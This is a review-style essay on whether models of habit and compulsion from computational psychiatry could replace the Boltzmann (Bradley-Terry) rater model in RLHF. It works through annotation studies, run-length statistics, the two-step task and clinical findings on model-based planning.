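# Models of habit and compulsion from computational psychiatry as models of human raters

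## What a preference label is assumed to mean, and what a habit is

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on human judgements. A person, called a rater, compares two outputs of the system and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Developers use many such labels to infer a reward, a numerical score for how good an output is by the rater's own standards. To do this, they need a theory of how raters' choices arise from what they value. The usual theory is that raters pick the better output most of the time and otherwise make random errors, which become rarer as the gap in quality widens.

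People's choices can also differ from what they value in a less random way, because people repeat what they did before, sometimes against their own wishes. Computational psychiatry, which describes mental disorders with mathematical models of learning and choice, has equations for this behaviour that could in principle replace the usual theory of the rater. No published study appears to have fitted one of the clinical models to preference labels for language models, so the case for doing so has to draw on psychology experiments, measurements of annotation data and some derivation.

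### From comparisons to a training signal

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers that people have written. It then learns from people's comparisons of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

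Developers use thousands of such records to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. They adjust it until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Then they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, because it can otherwise drift towards answers that score well only through flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels. Liu and colleagues derive one method from the other, which shows that both make the same assumption about raters.

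Human labels still enter training this way in 2026. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant way of tuning models to annotators' preferences, and according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers rely on it heavily and disclose little about how they do it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the production process as a cycle in which developers keep renewing both the preference data and the reward models. Other language models now supply some of the labels, and *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) lists both human and machine annotators as sources. Developers can also use human judgements indirectly, through an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this late stage of training, uses no new human labels and takes its rewards from a reward model that another group had already published. If the people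 behind such a reward model labelled partly out of habit, that habit could also affect the models trained with it.

What raters think they are reporting depends on their instructions. Raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" are meant to judge on the designers' behalf, while raters asked only "Which do you prefer?" choose their own standard. Coyne argues that developers seldom make clear which role they intend. In either case, the fitting procedure treats every click as a report of some underlying score.

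### The Boltzmann rater

The rule that connects scores to clicks is

P(A over B) = σ(β[r(A) − r(B)])

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the rater's choice depends on the difference in reward. Suppose A is better than B by 1. The rater picks A with probability σ(1) = 0.73 if β = 1, and σ(3) = 0.95 if β = 3. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at very large β the rater almost always picks the better output. The odds of picking A are e raised to the power β[r(A) − r(B)], which is about 2.7 to 1 for β = 1 and 20 to 1 for β = 3.

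A rater who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational, after the physics formula for how particles spread over energy levels at a given temperature. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used the rule in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons, and many papers on RLHF call it the Bradley-Terry model. In psychology and economics it is named after Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, who proposed the general choice rule in the late 1950s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning. Raters compared short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and the researchers fitted a reward function to their answers. They likened the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' points predicts who will win.

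InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 system that made RLHF standard for language models, used the same rule. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found it throughout the work they reviewed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. It also remains the starting point in robotics. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note in *Asking Smarter Questions* that researchers typically model raters as responding only to which option has the higher reward, without accounting for what the raters were attending to.

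To fit the rule, a developer searches for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. This means minimizing a total to which each label adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the rater's choice. In the example with β = 1, a label for A adds 0.31 and a label for B adds 1.31, so less probable choices affect the scores more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this procedure as maximum likelihood for a logit choice model, a standard tool in economics.

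The formula relies on several assumptions. The reward r(A) depends only on the prompt and the output, so it is the same in the rater's first minute of work as after the thousandth comparison. Predictions depend only on the difference in reward between the two outputs. Adding 10 to every reward therefore changes no prediction, and the absolute level of reward cannot be inferred from labels. Tripling every reward has the same effect on choice as tripling β, and Knox and colleagues explain that they usually leave β out for this reason. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that preferences under the rule must be transitive, so that someone who tends to prefer A to B and B to C also tends to prefer A to C. They report that real preferences violate both transitivity and the assumption that only differences in reward matter.

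The assumption that matters most for habit is that each label, given the prompt and the two outputs, is independent of the rater's earlier labels. The developer minimises a sum over labels, in which each term contains one prompt, two outputs and one choice. Shuffling the dataset therefore doesn't change the best-fitting reward function. The sum omits what the rater chose on the previous comparison, how often the rater had pressed the same button that morning, and whether a supervisor had approved.

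Researchers have relaxed the rule in other ways. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some errors even when the answer is obvious. This changes the formula to 0.05 + 0.9σ(β[r(A) − r(B)]), which cannot exceed 0.95. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a separate β, to allow for differences in care or expertise, and others that vary β with the type of prompt. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which is zero if the rater ignored that feature on a given question. None of these models makes the probability of a rater's next answer depend on the last one.

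Yet the work is repetitive enough that a psychologist would at least ask whether habit plays a part. Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged several hundred to several thousand pairs for each task, at three to five seconds a pair.

### Stored values and plans

Reinforcement learning is the theory of how an agent, whether animal, person or program, can learn from the consequences of its actions. The agent acts in some situation, receives a reward and moves on to a new situation. Here a reward is something the agent receives, such as food or points in an experiment. The word has a slightly different sense for preference labels, because the rater doesn't receive r(A). The rewards that follow a rater's click are more likely to be pay, a supervisor's approval or the end of a dull task.

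The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method by which an agent can learn values from errors in its own forecasts. After each action, the agent computes a prediction error, δ, which is the reward just received plus the value of whatever can follow, minus the old estimate. It then multiplies δ by a learning rate, η, which is a fraction, and adds the result to the old estimate.

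Suppose a rat presses a lever for a pellet worth 1, and nothing further follows. If η is 0.1 and the estimated value of pressing starts at zero, the estimate rises to 0.1 after one press, 0.19 after two, 0.27 after three and 0.88 after twenty.

In model-free learning, a rat stores a single number for the value of pressing a lever, with no record that pressing produces a pellet. In model-based learning, the rat learns that the lever leads to the pellet and, separately, how good the pellet is, then works out the value of pressing when it has to choose. This takes more time and computation, but makes it easier to adapt when the world changes. A model-based agent can correct one fact and derive the rest, while a model-free agent has to relearn every affected value from experience. Carvalho and colleagues treat this as a general trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, which any system faces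 when it stores answers in advance.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between goal-directed actions and habits. An agent takes a goal-directed action because it leads to an outcome the agent wants now. A habit is a tendency to respond to a situation as before, and it persists when the agent no longer wants the outcome. Many researchers equate habit with model-free learning, but others hold an older view that a habit is a direct link from situation to response. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) describe this as the classic view in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*.

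### The outcome devaluation test

A habit and a goal-directed action look alike as long as the outcome stays good. The outcome devaluation test distinguishes them by making the outcome worthless and checking whether the subject still acts to get it. In the classic version, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and also received a second food regardless of pressing. The experimenters then gave some of the rats an aversion to the lever food by pairing it with injections of lithium chloride, which causes illness. The control rats acquired an aversion to the free food instead. When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the lever food pressed less. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

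The lever delivered no food during that final test, because otherwise even a purely model-free rat could have pressed, tasted the food and lowered the stored value of pressing. Without food, a stored value would fade at the same rate in both groups, so the gap between the groups shows that the rats used knowledge of what pressing led to.

The classic experiment therefore demonstrates goal-directed action. Habit appeared when Adams trained rats for longer. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts that responses were sensitive to devaluation after moderate training but not after overtraining, and that many later studies replicated this. The insensitivity can be specific to one behavior. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* found that extended training made lever pressing in mice insensitive to devaluation, while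 their licking and checks for food stayed sensitive. By analogy, a rater could have a habit in one part of the job, such as favoring one button, and judge carefully in the rest.

People have proved much harder to test. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attempts. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks over one day or three, then fed them one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The group with three days of training kept pressing for it. Three later studies failed to reproduce the effect of training, although many of their participants kept pressing after either amount. Those people may have formed habits within a day, or they may still have wanted the snack. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Among 107 students,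 the length of training again made no difference, and far fewer people kept pressing. Habit-like pressing was more common where the devaluation had worked poorly or the participant had misunderstood it.

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) kept the reward the same but changed what produced it, so that people earned more by holding still than by responding. Across three preregistered experiments, people adjusted just as well on a response they had practised four times as much. Such failures to detect habits may partly reflect how much time people had to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants responded habitually when pressed to answer quickly, but in a goal-directed way when they had longer to prepare.

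Raters probably repeat the task enough to form a habit. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* estimates that a simple laboratory habit takes around 1,000 responses, possibly within a day, but notes that researchers have no agreed standard. However, laboratory subjects see the same cue each time, while a rater reads new text in every comparison. Only the layout, the buttons and perhaps some broad features of the answers recur. Persistence alone is also weak evidence of a habit. A rater who keeps choosing long answers after new guidelines discourage them may have a habit, or may just like long answers, much as some of the snack-eaters still wanted the snack.

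### Compulsion and computational psychiatry

A compulsion is repeated behaviour that a person continues despite harm to themselves and often despite wanting to stop. *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* gives the examples of people with stimulant use disorder, who keep taking the drug despite the risk to their families and jobs, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who cannot stop repetitive acts that may take up much of the day. Most habits do no such harm, and people would often endorse the habits they have. Researchers study habits and compulsions together because they hypothesize that an overactive habit system, or a weak goal-directed one, produces compulsions. *Disorders of compulsivity* reports a bias towards model-free learning in people with binge eating, methamphetamine addiction and obsessive-compulsive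 disorder.

*Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* reports the same pattern in the general population, where differences in model-based learning tracked the severity of self-reported obsessive-compulsive symptoms. Raters come from that population, so a model of this kind would not need to assume that any of them is ill.

Computational psychiatry builds and fits such models. It describes disordered decisions with the same quantities that reinforcement learning uses, as *Computational accounts of reinforcement learning and decision making in psychiatric disorders* (Chase, Wilson and Waltz, 2022) outlines. Reversal learning is a common experiment in the field. A participant repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which is correct most of the time, and learns by trial and error which it is. Then the experimenter switches which option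 is usually correct, without warning. A simple analysis measures how long the participant keeps choosing the previously correct option. A computational model instead assigns a probability to each choice, given all the choices and outcomes before it, and researchers adjust its parameters to make the participant's actual sequence of choices as probable as possible. One parameter might be the learning rate, and another might measure perseveration, the repetition of a recent response regardless of its result.

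Most of these models end in the same rule that RLHF uses, a logistic function with an inverse temperature, but differ in what goes into it. Replacing the Boltzmann rater would therefore keep much of the existing method and change P(A over B) to P(A over B, given h), where h is the rater's earlier labels, in order, and whatever followed from them. Two raters with identical tastes could then label the same pair differently because they had done different work that morning.

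Suppose a rater finds two answers equally good but picks the longer one 73% of the time, out of habit. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, that rate implies that the longer answer's reward is one point higher, so the language model learns to write longer answers. A model that includes h could explain the same choices as repetition and leave the two rewards equal.

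## Looking for signs of habit in labels already collected

A rater model that includes earlier labels is worth fitting only if earlier labels affect later ones. Developers can look for this effect in any dataset that records who gave each label and in what order. The most suggestive evidence so far comes from three students who sorted tweets by sentiment, a simpler task than comparing two answers.

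### Longer runs of the same label

For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues collected 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language with about 8 million speakers. Three undergraduates, all native speakers, practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements. They then worked separately through seven batches of 500, labelling each tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The software recorded when each label was made.

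Agreement between the students fell as the work went on. The researchers measured it with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random labelling. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth. The students also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels lasted about 1.4 to 1.5 tweets in the practice batch and 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was consistent for two students and weaker for the third. Those two also produced more runs of five or longer, mainly from the fifth batch on.

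Abdulmumin and colleagues call this "autopilot", meaning that the students repeated a label without considering each tweet afresh. They found little sign that the tweets had become harder, since agreement barely varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly software recognised its language as Setswana. Haste doesn't explain the disagreements either. The students sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet in practice to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the largest gain in speed came while agreement was still high. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. A more useful test for habit would be whether students answered faster when repeating their last label than when switching to another.

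Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time had similar energy and interpreted borderline cases similarly. Later batches coincided with end-of-term deadlines, so the students spread the work over more days. The students may also have sometimes sat together and talked, although they were supposed to work independently. Kappa was already down to 0.80 for tweets they labelled between a minute and an hour apart, and it seems unlikely that their energy or standards changed so much in an hour. If they did confer early on, part of the fall in agreement came from working apart, and habit need not have played a role.

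### How long runs would be by chance

Independent labels also form runs. Suppose a rater uses each label k with probability p_k, regardless of what came before. The next label then matches the current one with probability Σp_k², and the average run length is

mean run ≈ 1 / (1 − Σp_k²)

The released Setswana dataset contains 520 positive, 1,445 negative and 1,489 neutral tweets (shares of 0.15, 0.42 and 0.43). The squares of these shares add up to 0.384. If a student's labels were independent of one another, the mean run of identical labels would be 1/(1 − 0.384), or 1.62, and every 500 tweets would include about eight runs of five or more. The evidence for autopilot is therefore the increase in run lengths over time, since the lengths alone prove little.

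The practice batch is too small to be a good baseline for measuring that increase. In 65 tweets, the mean run typically varies by about 0.17 by chance, so values of 1.4 to 1.5 are compatible with 1.62. In a batch of 500 it typically varies by about 0.06, so 1.9 is hard to explain by chance. If a student copied the previous label on a fraction c of tweets and otherwise labelled independently, the mean run would be 1.62/(1 − c), so a mean of 1.9 would require copying on about 15% of tweets.

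However, the shares behind the figure of 1.62 come from the final labels, pooled across students and batches. Each student had their own shares, which may have changed. A student who marked 60% of tweets as neutral, 33% as negative and 7% as positive would produce a mean run of 1.90 and about 17 long runs per batch without copying anything. Such a shift is plausible, because 1,448 of the pairwise disagreements were between negative and neutral, against 420 for the next most common confusion, and the problem grew in later batches. A student who began to label doubtful tweets as neutral would produce longer runs and also disagree more with the others. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that managers consider a break or a discussion when the mean run exceeds 1.8, but shares of 55%, 37% and 8% would also produce a mean run above 1.8.

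A better test is to take a short stretch of one rater's labels, perhaps 50, and shuffle them many times. Shuffling keeps the share of each label but removes the order, so longer runs of the same label in the original than in the shuffled versions suggest that neighbouring labels are connected. The tweets themselves may explain the connection. If neighbouring tweets came from the same conversation, for example, a careful rater would often give them the same label. Comparing the runs with other raters' labels for the same tweets would help to rule this out.

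### Inconsistent answers

Other researchers have looked at whether raters contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels do not express a preference. They reanalysed the PRISM ratings and a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful it would be to answer a request. Both datasets use scales of roughly 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person had given similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. They found 136, of which 44 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no opinion and 14 to raters forming one on the spot. They judged this from the content, because they had no direct evidence of what the raters were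 thinking.

The paper's most striking result, on PluriHarms, uses a different measure, which does not depend on repeated questions. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater with at least five scores in a theme, they divided the variance of those scores by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores varied about as much within a theme as they did overall. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than raters above it.

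Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters and classified a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the classification of 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flips when the panels had only consistent raters and 11 when they had only inconsistent raters. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine the two counts. If so, removing the inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of prompts.

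The ratio does not measure habit, whichever figure is right. A rater can get a high ratio by making a real distinction between dangerous and educational questions about self-harm, while one who gives every such question 100 out of habit gets a low ratio. A developer who discards inconsistent raters could therefore keep some of the most habitual ones. The 13.2-point difference may also partly reflect strictness, because a strict rater tends to put everything in a harmful theme near the top of the scale.

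Even when raters judge the same pair twice, the results are hard to interpret. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. This much self-contradiction is no reason to abandon the standard model, because a Boltzmann rater would show about the same amount. Someone who picks a given answer 85% of the time makes the same choice twice with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 74%, and someone who picks it 71% of the time does so about 59% of the time.

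*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) secretly reversed four preference choices for each of 50 raters, and 39 of the raters noticed none of the reversals. They might have missed them because they had no firm opinion, or because they had chosen out of habit and had no particular reason to remember their answers.

### Rival explanations

Habit therefore has several rivals, which would leave different traces in an ordered log of labels.

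| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Habit | The last few responses predict the next one, even when the options' quality is taken into account, and the effect grows with practice. |
| Fatigue | Errors increase with time on task and decrease after a break, without necessarily favouring the previous response. |
| No opinion | Answers to repeated questions agree about as often as chance would predict, especially when the content is trivial. |
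| Drifting standards | The share of each label changes over hours or days, but the order within a short stretch doesn't matter. |
| Fixed side bias | One position wins too often from the start, and swapping the two answers reverses some choices. |
| Real preference | The rater favours the same kind of answer on either side and on different days, whatever the rater chose just before. |

CIFAR-10H, a public dataset of image labels, contains a clear case of disengagement. It records the labels, order and response times of 2,571 people who each classified 200 pictures. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one annotator who was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply, passing only six of ten attention checks. The researchers chose this person as an extreme example, so the case doesn't show how common the pattern is.

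In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found a subtler decline among 908 people who labelled batches of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom. A simple habit of repeating the more common answer fits less well. It could explain the drop in hate speech labels, which most tweets did not receive, but it should have made the offensive label more common over time, because more than half of the tweets received it.

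A change in an annotator's standards can show up as a jump between sessions. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. The researchers put the items in random order and hid 80 repeats among them. The first annotator kept the original label on 61 of the repeats and the second on 67. For one group of recent papers, the second annotator called 5.6% of items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. This suggests the annotator applied a new standard on the second day, because a growing habit should also have changed the rate within batches.

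Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another rival explanation, that stress changes what raters like. They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading disturbing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. In their model, the reward r depends on the rater's state as well as on the prompt and answer. Suppose that strained raters supply one label in five, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. The probability of picking that answer would then rise by 3 percentage points across all labels. If the two answers were otherwise equal, the reward model would learn a reward gap of about 0.12 in favour of the comforting one, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove it.

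Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data and describe their numbers as illustrative. Most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderation, which may differ from preference labelling. But they do specify that an audit should look for a preference for validating answers that rises with a rater's cumulative exposure to distressing content. The hypothesis loses support if label shares stay stable after the auditor controls for topic, model version and guideline changes. A habit would depend on the rater's own earlier choices, so two equally stressed raters could develop different ones.

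### Does one choice affect the next?

The most direct way to look for habit is to test whether a rater's last label predicts the next. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) ran this test on several crowdsourced datasets. They controlled for the correct answer, as given by experts. In the true-or-false tasks, they also controlled for how often each worker answered "true" on the other questions.

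In one of Mathur and colleagues' tasks, workers read about two events and decided which had happened first, a two-way choice much like a preference label. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, the coefficient on the previous answer was −0.57, so giving one answer multiplied the odds of giving it again by e^(−0.57), or 0.57. These workers tended to alternate, which is the opposite of habit. Workers who judged whether one sentence followed from another did the same, though less strongly. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers may have expected the answers to balance out, as gamblers expect red after a run of black. According to *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), researchers have found similar alternation in court decisions and loan reviews.

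The workers Mathur and colleagues left out of this comparison included some who had given the same answer to every question, whom the researchers regarded as opportunists. With everyone included, the coefficient in the event task was +0.20, which was not statistically significant. An average across raters can hide that some repeat themselves and others alternate, so an analyst should estimate the effect for each rater separately.

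On a third task, scoring machine translations from 0 to 100, workers did show some carry-over. The coefficient was only 0.03 for reliable workers but 0.19 for those whose work had failed quality control. Among the reliable workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence session to 0.015 in the last, whereas a habit should grow with practice. Averaging across workers did not remove the effect, because they all saw the sentences in the same order. With 15 workers' scores combined, translations that followed a good one scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker.

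Carry-over from the previous item also differs from carry-over from the rater's previous response. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a statistical model of graders, includes a parameter for how the previous candidate's quality affects a grader's severity towards the current one. A grader who becomes harsher after an excellent essay is judging the current essay against the last one, and need not have any habit.

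No published study appears to have measured how a rater's choice between language models' answers depends on the rater's previous choice. The available evidence is about the position of the answers. The human raters in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) saw the answers in random order and chose the second almost exactly half the time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second answer, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Neither result rules out individual habits, since raters who favour the first answer could cancel out raters who favour the second.

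*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study of human and machine evaluators, repeated 10% of comparisons with the two answers swapped. The human choices were over 90% consistent. If raters chose by position on a fraction h of comparisons and by content on the rest, swapping the answers would reverse about a fraction h of their choices, so h was below 10% on average. This limit applies to raters who always favour one side and, approximately, to raters who repeat the side they last chose.

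Positional habits are also fairly harmless when developers randomise positions, because they add errors without favouring any kind of answer. But a habit of choosing longer answers distorts the learned reward, and the swapping test would miss it because swapping positions doesn't change which answer is longer.

### Checking a preference dataset

An adaptation of Mathur and colleagues' method can test for both kinds of habit. For each rater, an analyst would fit

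log odds of choosing left on comparison t = a + b·q_t + c·s_(t−1) + d·q_(t−1)

The analyst can estimate q_t, how much better the left answer is on comparison t, from other raters' labels. The term s_(t−1) is +1 if the rater chose left last time and −1 otherwise. A fixed side bias appears in a, while b measures how closely the rater follows quality and should fall as the rater tires. The coefficient c is positive if the rater tends to repeat the last side and negative if the rater tends to alternate. The last term separates the effect of the previous choice from the effect of the previous pair's quality. Replacing "left" with "longer" throughout tests for a habit of choosing longer answers.

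The analysis needs a rater identifier, the order of the labels and the position of each answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters. A gradual change in a rater's standards can also make neighbouring labels resemble each other and produce a positive c, so an analyst should fit the equation separately to short stretches of each rater's work.

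A small *c* would not rule out old habits. Someone who has chosen longer answers for months may keep doing so whatever happened on the last comparison. In the length version of the equation, *a* combines this habit with any real liking for long answers. Separating the two requires a new experiment, such as a version of the outcome devaluation test.

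## First candidate: a mixture of planning and cached values

The most widely used model of habit in computational psychiatry combines model-based and model-free learning. It gives each action a planned value and a stored, or cached, value. In the model, people choose according to a weighted average of the two, and researchers usually treat a low weight on planning as a sign of habit.

Researchers estimate the weight with the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Psychiatric researchers have since used it extensively, according to *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa*.

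### The two-step task

*Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations* (Seow, Benoit and colleagues, 2021) used a version of the task that presents it as space travel. On each trial, the participant picks one of two spaceships. Ship A flies to one planet (say, the green one) 70% of the time and to the yellow planet 30%, while ship B does the reverse. Two aliens live on each planet, and the participant picks one of them to try to get treasure. In the standard design, each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant has to keep learning. A session has 150 to 200 trials, with about two seconds for each choice.

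Suppose the participant picks ship A, lands unexpectedly on the yellow planet and gets treasure. A planner now values the yellow planet more and leans towards switching to ship B, which is more likely to go there. Someone who relies on cached values has only learned that picking ship A ended well, and leans towards picking it again. If ship A had gone to the green planet as usual, both would lean towards repeating the choice, so rare flights are the most informative trials.

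The hybrid model combines the two values of each ship as follows:

Q = w·Q(model-based) + (1 − w)·Q(model-free)

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for someone who uses only cached values. The combined values then enter the same logistic rule as the Boltzmann rater's rewards, with one addition. If the participant chose ship A last time, the probability of choosing it again is

P(repeat A) = σ(β[Q(A) − Q(B) + p])

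Here β is the inverse temperature and p is a bonus for repeating the last choice, whatever its outcome. A negative p means the person tends to alternate.

### One trial in numbers

In this example, every value starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, β is 5 and there is no repetition bonus. The participant picks ship A, lands on the yellow planet and gets a treasure worth 1. The alien's value was 0.5, so the prediction error is 0.5. Multiplying the error by the learning rate gives 0.25, which raises the alien's value to 0.75.

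An eligibility parameter, λ, sets how much of the error at the end of the trial carries back to the cached value of the first choice. With λ = 1 all of it does, so ship A's cached value also rises to 0.75, just as it would after a common flight, while ship B's stays at 0.5.

The planner instead recalculates the value of each ship from the planets it might reach. The yellow planet is now worth 0.75, the value of its better alien, and the green planet is still worth 0.5. This makes ship A worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and ship B worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.

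Ship A's cached value is therefore 0.25 higher than ship B's, and its planned value is 0.10 lower. Combining these differences gives ship A an advantage of 0.25 − 0.35w. The table shows the resulting probability of repeating the choice, and the corresponding probability when the reward follows a common flight.

| Last trial | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after a rare flight | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
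| Reward after a common flight | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The repetition bonus can matter as much as either kind of learning. Healthy volunteers in one large study had an average p of about 0.19, and with that bonus even the pure planner would repeat the choice after a rare flight 61% of the time.

Researchers usually estimate w by fitting the model to a participant's whole sequence of choices. A simpler method looks only at how the previous trial affects the next choice. If a reward makes people repeat their choice whether the flight was common or rare, that suggests caching, while an effect that depends on the type of flight suggests planning.

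### Less planning in compulsive disorders

*Disorders of compulsivity* (2014) tested five groups of people on the task and compared each with about three times as many healthy volunteers of similar age and gender. The participants who had been dependent on alcohol or methamphetamine were abstinent at the time.

| Group | People | Average w | Average w of matched volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binge eating disorder, with obesity | 31 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
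| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Methamphetamine dependence | 22 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Alcohol dependence | 30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Obesity without binge eating | 31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The first three groups planned less than their matched volunteers, although each difference was only just significant, with p-values between 0.029 and 0.044. The groups did not differ from the volunteers in β at the first choice. This matters for a model of raters because the Boltzmann rule can already represent someone who chooses more randomly, whereas these patients differed in how much they planned. The binge eaters also had a larger repetition bonus, 0.35 against 0.19.

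Other studies are less clear about randomness. *Investigating disorder-specific and transdiagnostic alterations in model-based and model-free decision-making* found that small groups of people with depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and schizophrenia all chose more randomly than controls. A lower β would capture at least that part of their behaviour.

Voon, Baek and colleagues (2015), in *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance of goal-directed and habitual*, enlarged the obsessive-compulsive sample to 48 patients and compared them with 96 volunteers. The average w was 0.22 for the patients and 0.33 for the volunteers. This supports the first result but is not an independent replication, because the larger sample included patients from the earlier study.

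Thirty of the patients also played a second version of the task, in which they tried to avoid losing money, and they planned about as much as the volunteers did. Medication may have contributed to the patients' deficit. Patients taking antidepressants had an average w of 0.20, compared with 0.26 for those who took none, and only the medicated group differed significantly from the volunteers. But only 17 patients were unmedicated, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between them and the volunteers.

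The evidence on alcohol is mixed. In the 2014 study, people who had been abstinent for longer planned more, which might explain why the alcohol group as a whole looked normal. A 2024 paper by Ruan, Liu and colleagues, also called *Disorders of compulsivity*, found less planning on a three-stage task in 19 people with alcohol use disorder. But in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, w was unrelated to the severity of the disorder. The average w in that study was 0.63, nearly twice that of the healthy volunteers above. This gap suggests that w depends heavily on the version of the task and the sample, so a developer could not simply apply a value from a clinical study to raters.

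### Compulsive traits among online workers

The study closest to annotation work is *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, by Claire Gillan and colleagues (2016). Its participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, often including data labelling. They played the two-step task for a small bonus and then answered questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms.

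In the first experiment, with 548 people, model-based learning was 14% weaker for each standard deviation increase in obsessive-compulsive symptoms. Depression and anxiety showed no such link. The second experiment, with 1,413 people, found the same pattern for obsessive-compulsive symptoms, and also for eating disorders, impulsivity and alcohol addiction.

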